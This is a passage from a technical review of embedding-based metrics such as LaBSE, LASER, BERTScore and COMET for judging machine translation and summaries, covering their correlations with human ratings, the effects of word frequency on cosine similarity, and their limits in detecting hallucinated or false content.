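| chrF | 0.200 | 0.266 | 0.222 | 0.256 |
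| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.311 | 0.379 | 0.251 | 0.277 |

On translation, LaBSE did about as well as COMET and clearly better than the word-overlap scorers BLEU and chrF. The 0.02 difference between LaBSE and COMET is within the margin of error for a sample of this size. LASER's cosine reached only 0.093 for adequacy, so the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between LaBSE and a trained scorer.

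All the correlations are low, which may be partly because the two raters disagreed with each other. Even after the researchers removed the items with the most disagreement, the correlation between the raters' adequacy scores was as low as 0.54 for Hindi and Bengali.

The study's system-level results look much better, but they are weak evidence because each task had only three systems. LaBSE, LASER and most of the others ranked the systems exactly as the judges did, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

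Luxembourgish has no scorer trained for it. In *LUXMT Technical Report*, Rehlinger (2026) tried the cosine from LuxEmbedder, an encoder adapted to Luxembourgish, as a quality estimate for seven language models translating 500 sentences each into French, English and German. Cosine ranked the models in close to the same order as reference-based scorers did. For French, its Spearman correlation was 1.00 with BLEU and 0.82 with xCOMET.

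No human rated these translations, so the test shows only that LuxEmbedder agrees with other automatic metrics. It agreed best with metrics that count shared words and characters, and Rehlinger treats this as a reason for caution because such metrics are less reliable than trained ones. The test sentences also favoured LuxEmbedder, since Rehlinger had kept only the pairs to which it gave the highest cosines.

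Cosine similarity from LuxEmbedder may be more useful for filtering training data. Rehlinger trained a translation model on news sentence pairs above a cosine threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 discarded 85% of the pairs, but the model's score on BLEURT, a trained reference-based scorer, rose from 77.6 to 78.8. The articles were often not direct translations of each other, so the filter mainly had to find the pairs that matched.

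### Why summaries are harder

In the Indian-language study, LaBSE's correlation with the faithfulness of summaries was 0.132, about half that of ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with the reference. ROUGE-2 had an advantage, because Kulkarni and colleagues used the same ratings to pick the best of 48 versions of ROUGE, as well as the best of 144 versions of BERTScore. But chrF's correlation was also much higher than LaBSE's, at 0.222.

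Good translations of the same source contain the same facts because a translation has to convey everything in its source, but two good summaries of one article can choose different facts. A reference summary also leaves out most of the article, so comparing a summary with it often misses incorrect details. The machine summaries were usually longer than the human ones. In Hindi, GPT-4o mini's summaries averaged 268 tokens, compared with 145 for the human summaries. The extra content shifts the sentence vector whether it is true or not.

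Embedding scores have done better at judging what a summary covers. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) reports correlations with human judgement of 0.376 to 0.527 for ROUGE and BERTScore, and 0.707 for a language model judging coverage. The gap disappeared when the task was to pick the better of two summaries, where ROUGE and BERTScore agreed with people 72% to 82% of the time on average and the language model 74%. The scorers that worked for coverage did not work well for faithfulness.

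### BERTScore and frequent words

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, match each reference token x_i with the token y_j of the candidate text whose contextual vector has the highest cosine with it. The average of these cosines is the recall:

R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

Precision P is the average of each candidate token's best cosine with a reference token, and the final score is F = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference is "rusted metal bars" and the candidate is "rusty bars". If the best cosines for the three reference tokens are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.95, recall is 0.85. If those for the two candidate tokens are 0.90 and 0.95, precision is 0.925 and F is 0.89. The missing word "metal" lowers recall but not precision, so comparing the two can distinguish an omission from an addition.

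The scores fall in a narrow range, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the geometry of the embeddings. They take the average score over a million pairs of random sentences as a baseline b, and rescale each score R to (R − b)/(1 − b). This rescaling is the correction for a common vector, and it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Word frequency distorts cosine similarity in a way that no single baseline corrects. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took pairs of sentences that share a word and compared BERT's cosine between the word's two vectors with expert labels of "same meaning" or "different meaning". Among the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts labelled 54% of the pairs "same meaning", but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8, the paper's threshold for "same meaning".

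Their explanation is that a frequent word's vectors spread over a larger region. For 39,621 words, they measured the radius of the smallest ball containing ten of a word's contextual vectors, and found a correlation of 0.62 between this radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency. In two dimensions, suppose a ball of radius r has its centre at distance 10 from the origin and just touches the line along another word's vector w. Vectors in the ball then make angles of 0 to 2·arcsin(r/10) with w. If r = 3, the largest angle is 35 degrees, and every direction in that range has a cosine of at least 0.8 with w. If r = 6, the largest angle is 74 degrees, and only half of the directions have a cosine that high.

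Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the argument covers two different words, not the same word in two contexts. They also found that adding word frequency to a linear prediction of human similarity ratings increased the variation explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

In BERTScore, a correctly translated common word can therefore score lower than a correctly translated rare one. The effect should be small when comparing translations of the same sentence, because recall is computed over the same reference tokens each time, and larger when comparing translations of different sentences. Zhang and colleagues offer the option of weighting each token by its rarity, measured as −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. For six of the seven languages translated into English, this changed BERTScore's system-level correlation by less than 0.01. For Turkish, the weighting raised the correlation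 from 0.499 to 0.826, but with only five systems.

### Fluent text with false details

Embedding scores are good at finding text that is no longer about the same subject as its source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes work by Dale and colleagues that used the cosine between source and translation to detect hallucinated translations. LaBSE did this much better than LASER. Dale and Costa-jussà report an AUC of 0.98 for BLASER 2.0 on the same task, equal to COMETKiwi. But on the remaining translations in the same data, BLASER 2.0 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the human scores.

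Outside translation, errors often leave the topic unchanged. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested whether embeddings can detect false answers from systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. When the researchers made false answers by swapping answers between questions, the method detected them without flagging any correct answers. When a language model wrote plausible false answers instead, the method flagged every correct answer too.

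*MedMeta* (2026) had language models write conclusions for medical meta-analyses, once from the correct studies and once from versions with the findings negated. Averaged over six models, the conclusions' BERTScore was 0.842 with the correct evidence and 0.843 with the negated evidence. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared language models' descriptions of people with correct descriptions. The mean cosine was 0.88 when a judge model found that the answer showed real knowledge of the person and 0.80 when it didn't, but the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them, since an invented biography of a researcher still names the right field.

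An embedding score can also rank texts well but be far too lenient. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tests whether simplified legal sentences keep their legal meaning. Of all the scorers, BERTScore had the second-highest correlation with human ratings, yet it rated the sentences higher than the human judges did in 82% of cases. Calibration against human ratings could correct that leniency, but it couldn't help in the medical test, where true and false conclusions had the same average score.

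### Results by condition

The figures are correlations with human ratings unless the table states otherwise.

| Condition | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Single segments, source only, wide quality range | OmniSONAR cosine 0.431, MetricX 0.370 | Alastruey and colleagues |
| Single segments, source only, narrow quality range | E5 and LaBSE near 0 for English–Czech | Barančíková and Bojar |
| Single segments, with a reference | SONAR cosine 0.485, up from 0.359 with the source | Alastruey and colleagues |
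| Whole systems | LASER cosine 0.800 in 2017 but 0.139 in 2019 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Whole systems, Luxembourgish | Cosine ranked seven models much as other automatic scorers did; no human ratings | Rehlinger |
| Both languages well resourced | OmniSONAR cosine 0.576, xCOMET 0.601 | Alastruey and colleagues |
| Both languages low-resource | OmniSONAR cosine 0.453, xCOMET 0.385 | Alastruey and colleagues |
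| Output possibly in the wrong language | Multiplying by language confidence raised SONAR cosine from 0.359 to 0.429 | Alastruey and colleagues |
| Hallucinated translations | AUC of 0.98 for a trained scorer on SONAR vectors | Dale and Costa-jussà |
| Faithfulness of summaries | LaBSE cosine 0.132, ROUGE-2 0.258 | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Fluent conclusions from false evidence | Average BERTScore 0.843, compared with 0.842 from correct evidence | *MedMeta* |
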